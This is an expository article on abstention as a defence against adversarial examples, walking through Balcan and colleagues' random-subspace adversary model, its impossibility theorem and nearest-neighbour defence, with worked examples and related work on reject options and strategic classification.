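# Abstention against adversaries that move inputs in a classifier's feature space: what is proved and what it assumes

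## Adversarial examples, learned features and the option to abstain

A classifier abstains when it outputs "don't know" instead of a label. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) prove that an adversary who can move an input any distance in a random direction of the network's internal feature space can defeat a classifier that never abstains. They also prove that a classifier can withstand this adversary if it abstains on inputs far from its training data. The main assumptions are that the directions are random and, for the defence, that the network already separates the classes well in a feature space with many dimensions.

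### Feature vectors and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a label. AlexNet, a neural network for classifying photographs, does this in eight main layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights and adds up the results, and the first seven also set negative sums to zero. The seventh layer outputs a list of 4,096 numbers. This list is the picture's feature vector, written F(x) for a picture x, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. Balcan and colleagues write n2 for its dimension, which is 4,096 for AlexNet.

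The eighth and last layer turns features into a label. For each of 1,000 classes, it has 4,096 weights, one per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the class's score, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. This divides the feature space into regions, one for each label, so every point gets a label, however far it is from any training picture. This method works well on ordinary photographs because training tends to bring pictures of the same thing close together in feature space.

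An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. The search succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. In one set of photographs, AlexNet labelled all the altered versions "ostrich", though a viewer can hardly tell them from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

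Random noise harms classifiers much less than adversarial distortion does. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced networks' accuracy to zero with adversarial distortions of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still labeled about half of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size. Researchers are still studying why such directions exist, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same puzzle of two pictures that look identical to people but get different labels.

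### Lipschitz continuity

A function F is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′, the distance between F(x) and F(x′) is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels can be stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, makes no noticeable difference to the picture. The length of the whole change is 1/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 1.5. If cats and dogs lie 40 apart in feature space and the Lipschitz constant L is 2, the features of a cat picture can move by at most about 3, so they stay near the other cats. If L is 1,000, the limit is about 1,500, and the Lipschitz bound no longer rules out a move from the cats to the dogs.

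*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how invisible changes to an image can move a feature so far. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, where every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. Every change then pushes the feature in the same direction, and it moves by 150,528 × 0.1 × 1/255, or about 59. If the attacker had instead chosen at random whether to raise or lower each value, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the feature would typically have moved by about 0.15. This is why random noise is a poor attack. It also shows that a feature can move far without any unusual behaviour from the network, as long as there are many inputs and the attacker knows the weights.

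For a network of several layers, L is at most the product of the layers' constants. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on these constants for AlexNet. For the seven layers that lead to the feature vector, the bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12 and 4, and their product is about 198,000, ignoring the normalisation steps between layers. This product is only an upper bound, so the real movements may be far smaller. Szegedy and colleagues warn that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out.

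A network built from such layers always has some finite L, so "Non-Lipschitz" in the title of Balcan and colleagues' paper is best read as "with a constant too large to offer any protection". Their model takes the extreme case and lets the adversary move F(x) any distance within a random low-dimensional slice of feature space. They call large feature movement one key reason why networks are vulnerable, and mention two other explanations: networks may rely on brittle features that people cannot make sense of, or the boundary between classes may lie too close to the data.

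### Abstention and its two costs

A classifier that may abstain can fail by giving a wrong answer or by refusing an input that it should have handled. In medical diagnosis, a wrong answer may hurt a patient, while a refusal sends the case to a doctor and takes up their time. Reducing one kind of failure usually increases the other, so a designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

Chow (1957) attached weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in a machine for reading printed characters, but the usual reference is his 1970 paper, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits with the cost-based model of abstention. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a refusal a loss of c, and a right answer no loss. If the most probable label has probability p, then answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and refusing has a loss of c. Chow's rule minimizes the expected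 loss by answering when p is greater than 1 − c and refusing when it is smaller. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example, so the classifier answers only if p is above 0.8. At p = 0.88, answering has an expected loss of 0.12, which is less than 0.2. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3, so refusing is better. With two classes and a c of 0.5 or more, refusing never reduces the expected loss, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

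The rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but under attack the network's own scores are poor estimates of them. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. Abstaining whenever confidence fell below 0.8 would still have accepted most of those errors.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a region where the classes overlap or the model fits badly, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. The defence of Balcan and colleagues is a form of novelty rejection because it depends on how far an input's features lie from the training data, not on the network's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial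 examples among the inputs that call for novelty rejection, along with outliers from broken sensors and data that has drifted over time.

### Robust error and natural abstention rate

Balcan and colleagues use two measures to compare classifiers that may abstain. The robust error is the probability that the adversary can reach a point on which the classifier answers and is wrong. The natural abstention rate is the share of unattacked inputs on which the classifier abstains.

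Abstaining on an attacked input does not count as an error. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, defend this choice with the example of a self-driving car that is unsure about an object ahead. They argue that avoiding the object, coming to a controlled stop or handing over to a person are all much better than acting on a wrong label. The drawback is that neither measure counts attacks meant only to make the system refuse legitimate inputs, however often they succeed.

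Here is how the counting goes for ten test inputs, with one random draw of the directions open to the adversary.

| Test input | Output without attack | Worst output the adversary can cause | Robust error? | Natural abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right label | right label or "don't know" | no | no |
| 7 | right label | wrong label | yes | no |
| 8 | wrong label | wrong label | yes | no |
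| 9 | "don't know" | "don't know" | no | yes |
| 10 | "don't know" | wrong label | yes | yes |

The robust error is 3 out of 10 and the natural abstention rate is 2 out of 10. Input 8 counts as a robust error because the adversary may also leave an input where it is, so the robust error includes ordinary mistakes. Input 10 counts under both measures because the classifier abstains on the original, but the adversary can move it to a point where the classifier answers wrongly. With another draw of directions, the adversary might fail on input 7, and the robust error would then be 2 out of 10. Balcan and colleagues average over all draws, so the robust error is a probability even for a single input. The natural abstention rate does not depend on the draw because it involves no adversary.

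Robust error and the natural abstention rate need to be read together. A classifier that always abstains has a robust error of zero, but it is useless because its natural abstention rate is 100%. Laidlaw and Feizi make the same point with a slightly different measure. Their "natural error" counts unattacked inputs that the classifier refuses or gets wrong, which would include inputs 8, 9 and 10 in the table, and they propose minimising a weighted sum of natural and adversarial error. Balcan and colleagues also add their two measures together when tuning their classifier, weighting refusals by Chow's c.

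### Nearest-neighbour classification

Balcan and colleagues tune a variant of nearest-neighbour classification, which keeps all the training examples with their labels. For a new input, it computes the distance to each example and copies the label of the closest. Some versions take a vote among the k closest examples, but Balcan and colleagues use only the closest one. They measure straight-line distance between feature vectors instead of between raw pictures. F is not changed after training, and the nearest-neighbour rule replaces the final layer that turned features into labels.

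Suppose the feature space has only two dimensions, with training cats at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and a training dog at (10, 0). A new picture with features (3, 0) is 2 away from the closest cat and 7 away from the dog, so the rule labels it a cat, which seems reasonable. But the plain rule still labels a picture with features (1000, 3) a dog, because the dog is the closest training point, even though it is about 990 away.

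The plain nearest-neighbor rule has the same weakness as AlexNet's last layer because it assigns a label to every point in the space, including the vast empty regions into which an adversary with unlimited reach can move an input. But it also computes the distance to the closest training example, which a designer can use to detect inputs in those regions. Balcan and colleagues propose abstaining when this distance is too large.

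### Publication history

Balcan, Blum and colleagues first released this work as a preprint in October 2020, titled *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists an intermediate version titled *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?* The Journal of Machine Learning Research published the final version in 2023 (volume 24) as *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*.

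The main results are the same in the 2020 preprint and the later text, but the theorem numbers differ. The theorem that every classifier without abstention is vulnerable is Theorem 4.1 in the preprint and Theorem 3.1 in the later text. The error bound for the nearest-neighbour rule is Theorem 5.1 in the preprint and Theorem 4.1 in the later text. The preprint places the feature space in the network's "penultimate layer" and the later text places it in the "final layer", but both terms mean the last list of numbers before the labels. The later text also adds a second motivation, strategic classification, in which the people or firms being classified adjust whatever they can to get a better result. In one example, a company that wants to rate well as an employer changes its ratio of managers to associates by handing out new job titles, without changing pay or duties.

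## The adversary: unlimited movement in a random subspace

Balcan and colleagues model an adversary that moves feature vectors directly instead of changing pixels. They assume that some invisible change to the picture produces each movement, but they don't address how an attacker would find that change. An attack on one test input has five steps.

1. The designer trains the network F and fixes a classifier, which gives a label or "don't know" for every point of the feature space. Neither changes afterwards.
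2. A test input x arrives, with true label y. The network turns it into the feature vector F(x), a list of n2 numbers.
3. A random draw determines a subspace S of dimension n3. All subspaces of that dimension are equally likely, and the adversary cannot influence the draw.
4. The adversary replaces F(x) with any point of F(x) + S, the set of points that lie in the directions of S from F(x). There is no limit on the distance.
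5. The classifier receives the new point. The adversary wins if the classifier outputs a label other than y.

The true label stays the same throughout, because a change that nobody can see does not turn a cat into a dog.

If n3 is 1, F(x) + S is a line through F(x), and the adversary can move the features along it in either direction. If n3 is 2, F(x) + S is a plane. For larger n3, S is built from n3 random directions v1, v2, and so on, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The adversary can reach every point of the form F(x) + a1v1 + a2v2 + …, where the coefficients a1, a2, and so on can be any real numbers.

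In the earlier two-dimensional example, the training cats are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the training dog is at (10, 0) and a new cat picture is at (3, 0). If the random draw gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), the adversary can move the picture's features 10 units along it to (9, 8). That point is about 8.1 from the dog and 11.3 from the closest cat, so the plain nearest-neighbour rule classifies the picture as a dog and the adversary wins.

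The adversary knows F, x, S, the true label and the classifier's rule, so a defence cannot depend on keeping any of them secret. In symbols, the robust error of a classifier f on the input x is

E over S of 1{some point e in F(x) + S has f(e) ≠ y and f(e) ≠ "don't know"},

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Balcan and colleagues picture the network as squashing the small ball of inputs around x into an infinitely wide, infinitely thin pancake. Their impossibility result already holds for n3 = 1, and their defence works even if n3 is as large as n1, the number of values in the input, provided that n3 is much smaller than n2. A small ball of inputs has only n1 independent directions, so to a first approximation a smooth network can spread it over at most n1 directions in feature space. In a network with far more features than input values, S would therefore be low-dimensional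 automatically. AlexNet has about 150,000 input values and only 4,096 features, so for networks like it the low dimension of S has to be assumed.

### Why the directions have to be limited and random

If the adversary could move F(x) any distance in any direction, it could move it to a point that the classifier labels as something other than y. Abstention would not help, because a useful classifier has to answer somewhere. If it answers "dog" near the features of its training dogs, the adversary can make a cat's features identical to those of a training dog. The slides for *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?* give this as the reason for restricting the adversary.

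A small Lipschitz constant restricts the adversary by limiting how far it can move an input in feature space. Balcan and colleagues instead limit the directions in which it can move. Their defence depends on those directions being random, not just few, because an adversary that could choose its own direction would need only one dimension, the line from F(x) through a dog in the training set.

Choosing the subspace at random severely restricts the adversary when there are many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If a training dog's features are 40 away from a cat's, the closest point on a random line through the cat's features is typically still about 39.995 from the dog's. A larger subspace lets the adversary get closer. With n3 = 1,024, the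 closest point is typically about 40 × √(1 − 1024/4096), or 34.6, from the dog's features.

An adversary that can move an input any distance within a random subspace usually cannot bring it close to a particular training example, but it can move the input into regions with no training examples, which a classifier without abstention has to label.

### The order of moves

Balcan and colleagues compare their model to smoothed analysis, a way of studying algorithms that also combines an adversary with randomness. Spielman and Teng (2004), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, used it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation problems, is fast in practice although contrived inputs can make it extremely slow. In their analysis, an adversary picks the worst input, and small random noise then alters it. They proved that the method's expected running time on the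 altered input grows only polynomially with the input's size.

In the feature-space model, the random draw comes before the adversary's choice. The two quantities look like this:

- Smoothed analysis: the maximum, over the adversary's choices, of the expected harm after the noise.
- Random-subspace adversary: the expectation, over the draws of S, of the greatest harm the adversary can do within S.

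An adversary who moves after the random draw does at least as well as one who moves before it, given the same choices and the same randomness, because the expectation of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum of an expectation. Suppose the draw gives line A or line B with equal probability, and the classifier is wrong only at distance 10 on line A and only at distance 20 on line B. An adversary who has to name one of these distances before the draw wins half the time, while one who sees the line first always wins.

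The slides call this a "smoothed adversary" because the random choice of subspace still limits what it can do. They write n1 and n2 for the dimensions that the paper calls n2 and n3. The defence extends to subspaces that are not chosen uniformly at random, as long as no small group of them is too likely.

The classifier is also fixed before S is drawn, so it cannot depend on S. The impossibility result depends on this order. In three or more dimensions, random lines through finitely many distinct points almost never cross, so a designer who knew all the lines in advance could give each line the label of the input it passes through. The adversary would then find only correct labels, even if the classifier never abstained.

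### An example with integer points

Balcan and colleagues give a concrete function that behaves like their adversary. All natural inputs have whole-number coordinates, such as (0, 3) or (7, −2), and the adversary may move an input by at most 1/4. Write int(x) for the point with whole-number coordinates that is nearest to x, and frac(x) for the difference x − int(x). If x is (0.9, 0.8), for example, int(x) is (1, 1) and frac(x) is (−0.1, −0.2). The network computes

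F(x) = x + ⟨w, frac(x)⟩w.

Here w is a long random vector, drawn separately for each whole-number point, and ⟨w, frac(x)⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. On natural data frac(x) is zero, so F leaves every natural input unchanged, and tests on natural data would never reveal a problem.

Suppose the true label is "positive" if the first coordinate is at least 1/2 and "negative" otherwise. The adversary can never change the true label, because it can raise a first coordinate of 0 to at most 0.25 and lower a first coordinate of 1 to no less than 0.75. The classifier applies the same test to the feature vector, so it classifies all natural data correctly.

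Suppose the natural input (0, 3), which is negative, has the random vector w = (60, 80), of length 100. The adversary changes the input by (0.12, 0.16), a move of length 0.2.

- The new input is (0.12, 3.16). Its nearest whole-number point is still (0, 3), so frac(x) is (0.12, 0.16).
- The inner product is 60 × 0.12 + 80 × 0.16 = 7.2 + 12.8 = 20.
- The feature vector is (0.12, 3.16) + 20 × (60, 80) = (1200.12, 1603.16).

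Moving the input by 0.2 has moved its feature vector by about 2,000. The first feature is now far above 1/2, so the classifier outputs "positive" and the adversary wins.

How far the features move depends on the direction of the input change. If the adversary had moved by (0.16, −0.12), which also has length 0.2 but is perpendicular to w, the inner product would have been zero and the features would have moved by only 0.2. The points the adversary can reach form a strip about 5,000 long and half a unit wide. As w gets longer, the strip looks more like an infinite line in a random direction, which is the case n3 = 1.

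Abstaining on points far from the training data is not enough to stop this attack. If all the training data had coordinates between 0 and 10, a classifier could abstain on the point (1200.12, 1603.16), which would be almost 2,000 away from the nearest training example. But with a much smaller change to the input, of about 0.00014, the adversary can stop near (0.84, 4.12), which is only 0.2 from the natural positive point (1, 4). In two dimensions, a random line often passes close to something of the wrong class. Abstaining far from the training data becomes a good defence only when there are many more dimensions, because a random line is then much less likely to pass that close.

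### Strategic classification

The same model can describe the company that hands out new job titles to get a better rating as an employer. Suppose the company can adjust n3 such quantities, and adjusting each one moves the company's features along a fixed direction, in proportion to the size of the adjustment. If the company can adjust the quantities without limit, it can move from F(x) by any linear combination of these directions, so it can reach every point in F(x) + S. The model draws S at random because the rating agency does not know the directions when it publishes its rule.

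Most work on strategic classification assumes that the classifier's designer knows more than this. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models an agent who divides limited effort among several activities. A matrix of known rates converts that effort into features. In the paper's main example, a student can study (which raises both the test and homework scores), cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them.

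If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the student's grade more than an hour of studying. If both scores count equally, an hour of studying raises the average by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5, so the student studies. But if cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, the student can replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each and get the same scores with 0.2 hours left over, so no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can make this student study.

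The teacher needs the conversion rates to determine which case applies and how to weight the scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this knowledge an important assumption of their model and leave the case where the teacher lacks it to future work. More recent work, such as *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), adds indirect effects, where effort spent on one feature also changes the features that depend on it. It again uses a matrix to convert effort into total change.

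Balcan and colleagues consider a designer who does not know the matrix and has to publish the classifier before seeing anyone manipulate it. Their agents also have no budget limiting their movement, so they are stronger than Kleinberg and Raghavan's. However, the random-subspace model does not distinguish gaming from improvement. A student who studies learns more, but in this model the true label never changes, so all movement counts as manipulation.

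Abstention can also help when the designer knows how far agents will move their features. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives an example with a single feature, spread evenly between −2 and 2, where the agents with positive values deserve a positive decision. Every agent wants one and will move its feature by up to K to get it. Let K be 1, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for an abstention. A classifier that always answers and accepts everyone from 0 upwards has an expected loss of 0.25, because the agents between −1 and 0 all move up to 0. If the classifier instead abstains between −1 and 1 and accepts from 1 upwards, only deserving agents can reach the accepted range. The expected loss falls to 0.05, all of it from abstaining on the agents between −1 and 0.

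The benefit disappears once K is above 4 and every agent can cross the whole range. All of them then get a positive decision, half of them wrongly, and the loss is 1/2 wherever the designer puts the threshold. The random-subspace model would predict this for a single feature, because a line in a one-dimensional space is the whole space, so choosing it at random doesn't restrict the adversary.

The impossibility result applies less well to strategic classification than the defence does. It guarantees that members of at least one class can often get a different label, but not that they would want it. If an agency rated every unusual company "bad", the vulnerable class might be the good companies, which have no reason to seek a bad rating. For a company that wants a good rating, a default of "bad" has much the same effect as "don't know", since neither gives it that rating. The result is more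 worrying where every wrong label does harm, as when a self-driving car misreads a sign.

### What the model is for

Balcan and colleagues say they intend the model for a team that has already trained its network, not as a target for designing new networks or training methods. The team may have used adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data. Its network separates natural pictures of different classes well, but attackers can still move too many test inputs across the decision boundary. The advice is to keep the network as it is and change the last step, so that the classifier abstains when an input's features are too different from the training data.

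They also acknowledge that the model is an abstraction. In a real network, the features can move only so far, and the directions open to an attacker do not form an exact subspace. How random those directions are has to be measured in experiments on trained networks.

Each of these simplifications strengthens one of the two main results and weakens the other. Unlimited distance strengthens the defence result, because a rule that withstands an adversary with unlimited reach also withstands one that can go only part of the way along the same directions. But it weakens the impossibility result as a statement about real networks, where the adversary may run out of reach before it gets to a wrong label. Randomness strengthens the impossibility result, because even an adversary that doesn't choose its direction can beat every classifier that must answer. It weakens the defence result, because a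 real attacker who can find a direct route to another class will take it.

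## Why every classifier that must answer loses

The impossibility theorem covers every classifier that partitions the feature space, giving each point exactly one label and never "don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that for any such classifier with two or more labels, any data distribution, any feature map F and any δ > 0, at least one class y* has the following property. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of the examples x in that class, a random direction v has a probability of at least 1/2 − δ of leading from F(x) to a point F(x) + Δv, with Δ > 0, whose label is not y*.

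With δ = 0.05, for example, the adversary succeeds with a probability of at least 45% on at least 95% of the pictures in some class. The theorem holds for any data, even if the network sends every cat to one point and every dog to another. It also needs only one random direction (n3 = 1). A larger random subspace contains a random line, so it gives the adversary at least as good a chance. The bound may understate the adversary's chance because it counts only moves forward along v, while the adversary in the model may also move backward.

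### The proof by volume

The proof compares volumes inside a ball that is very large compared with the data.

1. Choose a radius r_δ so that, in every class, at least 1 − δ of the feature vectors lie within r_δ of the origin.
2. Choose a much larger radius R, so that a ball of radius R still overlaps at least 1 − δ of its old volume after moving by r_δ.
3. Take the ball of radius R around the origin. The labels divide it among themselves, so at least one label fills half of it or less. Call this label y*.
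4. Take an example x of class y* with F(x) within r_δ of the origin, and draw a second ball of radius R around F(x). At least half of the first ball has labels other than y*, and the second ball misses at most a share δ of the first. At least 1/2 − δ of the second ball therefore has wrong labels.
5. Pick a random point in the second ball. It has a wrong label with a probability of at least 1/2 − δ. Seen from the centre of a ball, a random point lies in a random direction, so a random direction from F(x) leads to a wrong label with at least this probability.

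The last step of the proof requires the classifier to answer everywhere. If a point does not have the label y*, it then has some other label, and the adversary wins by moving there. If the classifier answered "don't know" on most of the ball, it would usually refuse to label the random point.

The journal text doesn't specify the size of R, but in the 2020 preprint Balcan and colleagues set it to √n2/δ times r_δ. The formula includes a square root because a ball and its shifted copy overlap less in higher dimensions. A disc of radius 100 that moves by 1 still covers 99.4% of its old area, but a 512-dimensional ball of the same radius covers only about 91% of its old volume after the same move. For 512 dimensions and δ = 0.05, the formula makes R about 450 times r_δ. Nearly all of that ball contains no data, and more than half of its volume lies in the outermost 0.2% of its radius. The wrong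 labels in the proof are therefore mostly at distances of about 450 times the radius of the data.

Bending the boundary to protect one class exposes the other. Suppose the classifier answers "dog" only inside a ball of radius 10 around the training dogs and "cat" everywhere else, and a cat's features lie 40 from the centre of the ball. In two dimensions, 16% of the lines through the cat hit the ball. In three dimensions only 3% do, and in 512 dimensions practically none, so the cats are safe. But every line through a dog leaves the ball, so the adversary can make the classifier call every dog a cat. Balcan and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a curved boundary.

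### More labels

The proof gives more than the theorem claims. The bounds below are extensions of it, which Balcan and colleagues do not state.

Let f_y be the share of the large ball that has label y. Steps 4 and 5 work for any class and show that, for nearly every example of class y, the classifier loses with probability at least 1 − f_y − δ. The shares of the k labels add up to 1, so some label fills at most 1/k of the ball. For nearly every example of that label's class, the classifier loses with probability at least 1 − 1/k − δ. This bound is 0.9 − δ for ten labels and 0.999 − δ for AlexNet's thousand.

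At most one label can fill more than half of the ball, so every other class loses with a probability of at least 1/2 − δ. With a thousand labels, at most nine can each fill more than a tenth of the ball, so at least 991 classes lose with a probability of at least 0.9 − δ.

If class y has frequency p_y in the data, the shares also imply that the robust error over all inputs is at least 1 − Σ p_y f_y − 2δ. The sum is an average of the class frequencies, weighted by the volume shares f_y, so it can't exceed the frequency of the most common class. The robust error doesn't depend on δ, which can be arbitrarily small if the ball is large enough. A classifier that must answer therefore has a robust error of at least 1 minus the frequency of the most common class.

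If 70% of the pictures are cats and 30% are dogs, this minimum is 30%. A program that ignores the picture and always answers "cat" has a robust error of 30%, so no classifier that must answer can do better than that program against this adversary. The classifier with the small dog ball comes very close to the same 30% in high dimensions, and it also labels unattacked pictures correctly.

### Linear classifiers

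A linear classifier with two classes divides the feature space along a hyperplane, the set of points z where w · z = b for some weight vector w and number b. If the adversary moves F(x) a distance t along the direction v, the score w · z changes by t(w · v). Unless v is parallel to the hyperplane, which has probability zero, some value of t moves the point across. The adversary can choose a positive or negative t, so it wins on every input of both classes.

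If the adversary could move only forward, the boundary would lie ahead of it in only half of the directions, so it would win with probability exactly 1/2 for both classes. The theorem's 1/2 is therefore the best possible constant for forward moves with two labels.

A linear classifier's robust error is 100% for any number of classes. AlexNet's score for class j is w_j · z + b_j. Far out along a direction v, the class with the largest w_j · v has the highest score. In the opposite direction these products change sign, so the class with the smallest w_j · v has the highest score. The two ends of a random line therefore have different labels, and at least one of them is wrong. Balcan and colleagues also measured 100% robust error for linear classifiers in their experiments.

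This is far worse than the general bound's minimum error, which is 50% for two equally common classes. The classifier with the small dog ball nearly reaches that minimum by misclassifying all the dogs. A linear classifier fails on both classes because each of its regions extends to infinity on one side only.

### Changes to a single coordinate

The theorem can fail even when the adversary can move a feature vector an unlimited distance. Balcan and colleagues show this with an adversary who can change one coordinate of the vector by any amount but cannot change the others.

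In their example, the feature space has three dimensions, with all positive examples at (1, 1, 1) and all negative examples at (−1, −1, −1). The adversary can move a positive example only to points with at least two coordinates equal to 1, and a negative example only to points with at least two equal to −1. No point meets both conditions, so a classifier can label every reachable point correctly without abstaining. A majority vote does this by answering "positive" if at least two coordinates are above zero and "negative" otherwise. With only two coordinates, this defence would fail because the adversary could move examples of both classes to (1, −1).

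The majority vote also works in higher dimensions. If the classes lie at (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1), it gives the right answer whenever the adversary changes fewer than half of the coordinates, even if the adversary picks them after seeing the input.

The same vote fails when the adversary moves inputs along a random direction. For example, moving the positive example (1, 1, 1) by 10 along v = (0.6, −0.64, −0.48) takes it to (7, −5.4, −3.8), which has two negative coordinates, so the classifier answers "negative". In an odd number of dimensions, this attack works along almost every line, because the line's far ends have opposite signs in every coordinate and so get opposite labels.

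The volume proof fails at step 5 if the adversary can change only a single coordinate. The reachable points then form a few lines, which have no volume, so a random point in a ball almost never lies on them. The classifier can label these lines correctly no matter how it labels the rest of the ball. If the adversary moves in a random direction instead, labeling such a small set correctly is not enough.

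Balcan and colleagues say that a 2019 paper by Shamir and colleagues inspired their theorem. Shamir's group also studied unlimited changes to a few coordinates, but in the input rather than the feature space, and attacked classifiers that divide the space with a limited number of hyperplanes. Their adversary can choose which wrong label the classifier gives, while the random-subspace adversary aims only for any wrong label. But the theorem by Balcan and colleagues covers partitions of any shape and needs only one random direction.

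### How far the adversary has to move

How well the theorem describes a real network depends on how much distance the adversary needs.

Suppose the features form two tight clusters, r apart in 512 dimensions, and the classifier puts a flat boundary midway between them. The boundary is r/2 from each cluster, so an attacker who could choose the direction would have to move an input just over r/2 to cross it. Along a random direction v, the distance to the boundary is (r/2)/|v₁|, where v₁ is the component of v perpendicular to the boundary. In 512 dimensions the median of |v₁| is about 0.030, so the median distance is about 17r. In 4,096 dimensions it would be about 47r.

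The following table gives the share of random lines on which an adversary with limited reach can still cross the boundary in 512 dimensions.

| Greatest distance the adversary can move | Share of lines on which it wins |
|---|---|
| r | about 8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 2r | about 1 in 100 million |
| 5r | about 2% |
| 10r | about 26% |
| 17r | about 51% |
| 100r | about 91% |
| 1,000r | about 99% |

Under the impossibility theorem, an adversary with unlimited reach would win on every input against a classifier that always answers, but one who can move the features only as far as the distance between the classes practically never wins. The theorem is therefore about very long movements. It describes a network well if the features can move 100 times the distance between classes, but if they can move only once or twice that distance, a plain linear classifier can withstand a single random direction and doesn't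 need to abstain.

The shape of the boundary also matters. A dog at the centre of the small ball from the earlier example is 10 away from the boundary in every direction, so an attacker with a reach of just over 10 can get it misclassified. If the boundary were flat and also 10 away, the median distance to it along a random line would be about 335. Curving the boundary around the dogs protects the cats but exposes the dogs to attackers with a much shorter reach.

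### Larger random subspaces

An adversary limited to small changes can still succeed if it has more directions to combine. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analyze this in *Robustness of classifiers* for what they call semi-random noise. They draw a random subspace of dimension m in a space of dimension d, then find the smallest change within it that alters the label. As in the random-subspace model, the subspace is drawn before the change is chosen, but they study changes to the input and ask how long the change must be.

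For a flat boundary, the best move within the subspace is along the projection of the direction that points straight at the boundary. The projection of a unit vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace typically has length √(m/d), so reaching the boundary this way takes a move about √(d/m) times the shortest distance to it. When m is 1% of d, the move must be about 10 times the shortest distance. In a picture, a change of that size may still be too small to see, and Fawzi and colleagues conclude that mostly random, only mildly adversarial noise can fool a classifier that is highly vulnerable to worst-case noise.

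In the example with two clusters in 512 dimensions, a subspace of dimension 128 brings the typical required distance down to 2 × r/2, or r. An adversary with a reach of r now wins about half the time, compared with a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³⁴ on a random line. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for flat boundaries also bounds the spread around the typical value. For these two classes, the required distance lies between 0.83r and 1.26r with probability above 94%.

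The result also holds for curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. Curvature is measured by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from both sides at its tightest spot, and a smaller ball means greater curvature. The boundary of the small dog ball is far too curved to meet this condition, so the formula doesn't predict the safety of the cats or the short distance for the dogs.

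Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They used 1,000 random samples for each network and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the full dimension. The average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, which suggests the boundaries of these networks are fairly flat near the data.

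These tests concern pixels, but the formula applies more directly in feature space. The last layer of a network like AlexNet is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is exactly flat.

### Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) concludes that the option to abstain hardly helps against adversarial examples, which seems to contradict Balcan and colleagues. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. A detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Rejecting x itself counts as an error.

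Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input z, this classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects z, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector does not reject, and output the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

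Suppose an attacker has moved x to z, by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds a point that the detector labels, because x itself is such a point and lies within ε/2 of z. By the triangle inequality, any point the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust within that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. The new classifier is therefore correct for every change of up to ε/2.

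The search is usually far too slow to run, so this isn't a practical defence. Tramèr uses it to test published claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results would imply a classifier much more robust than the best known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, for instance, the claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known one had 30%.

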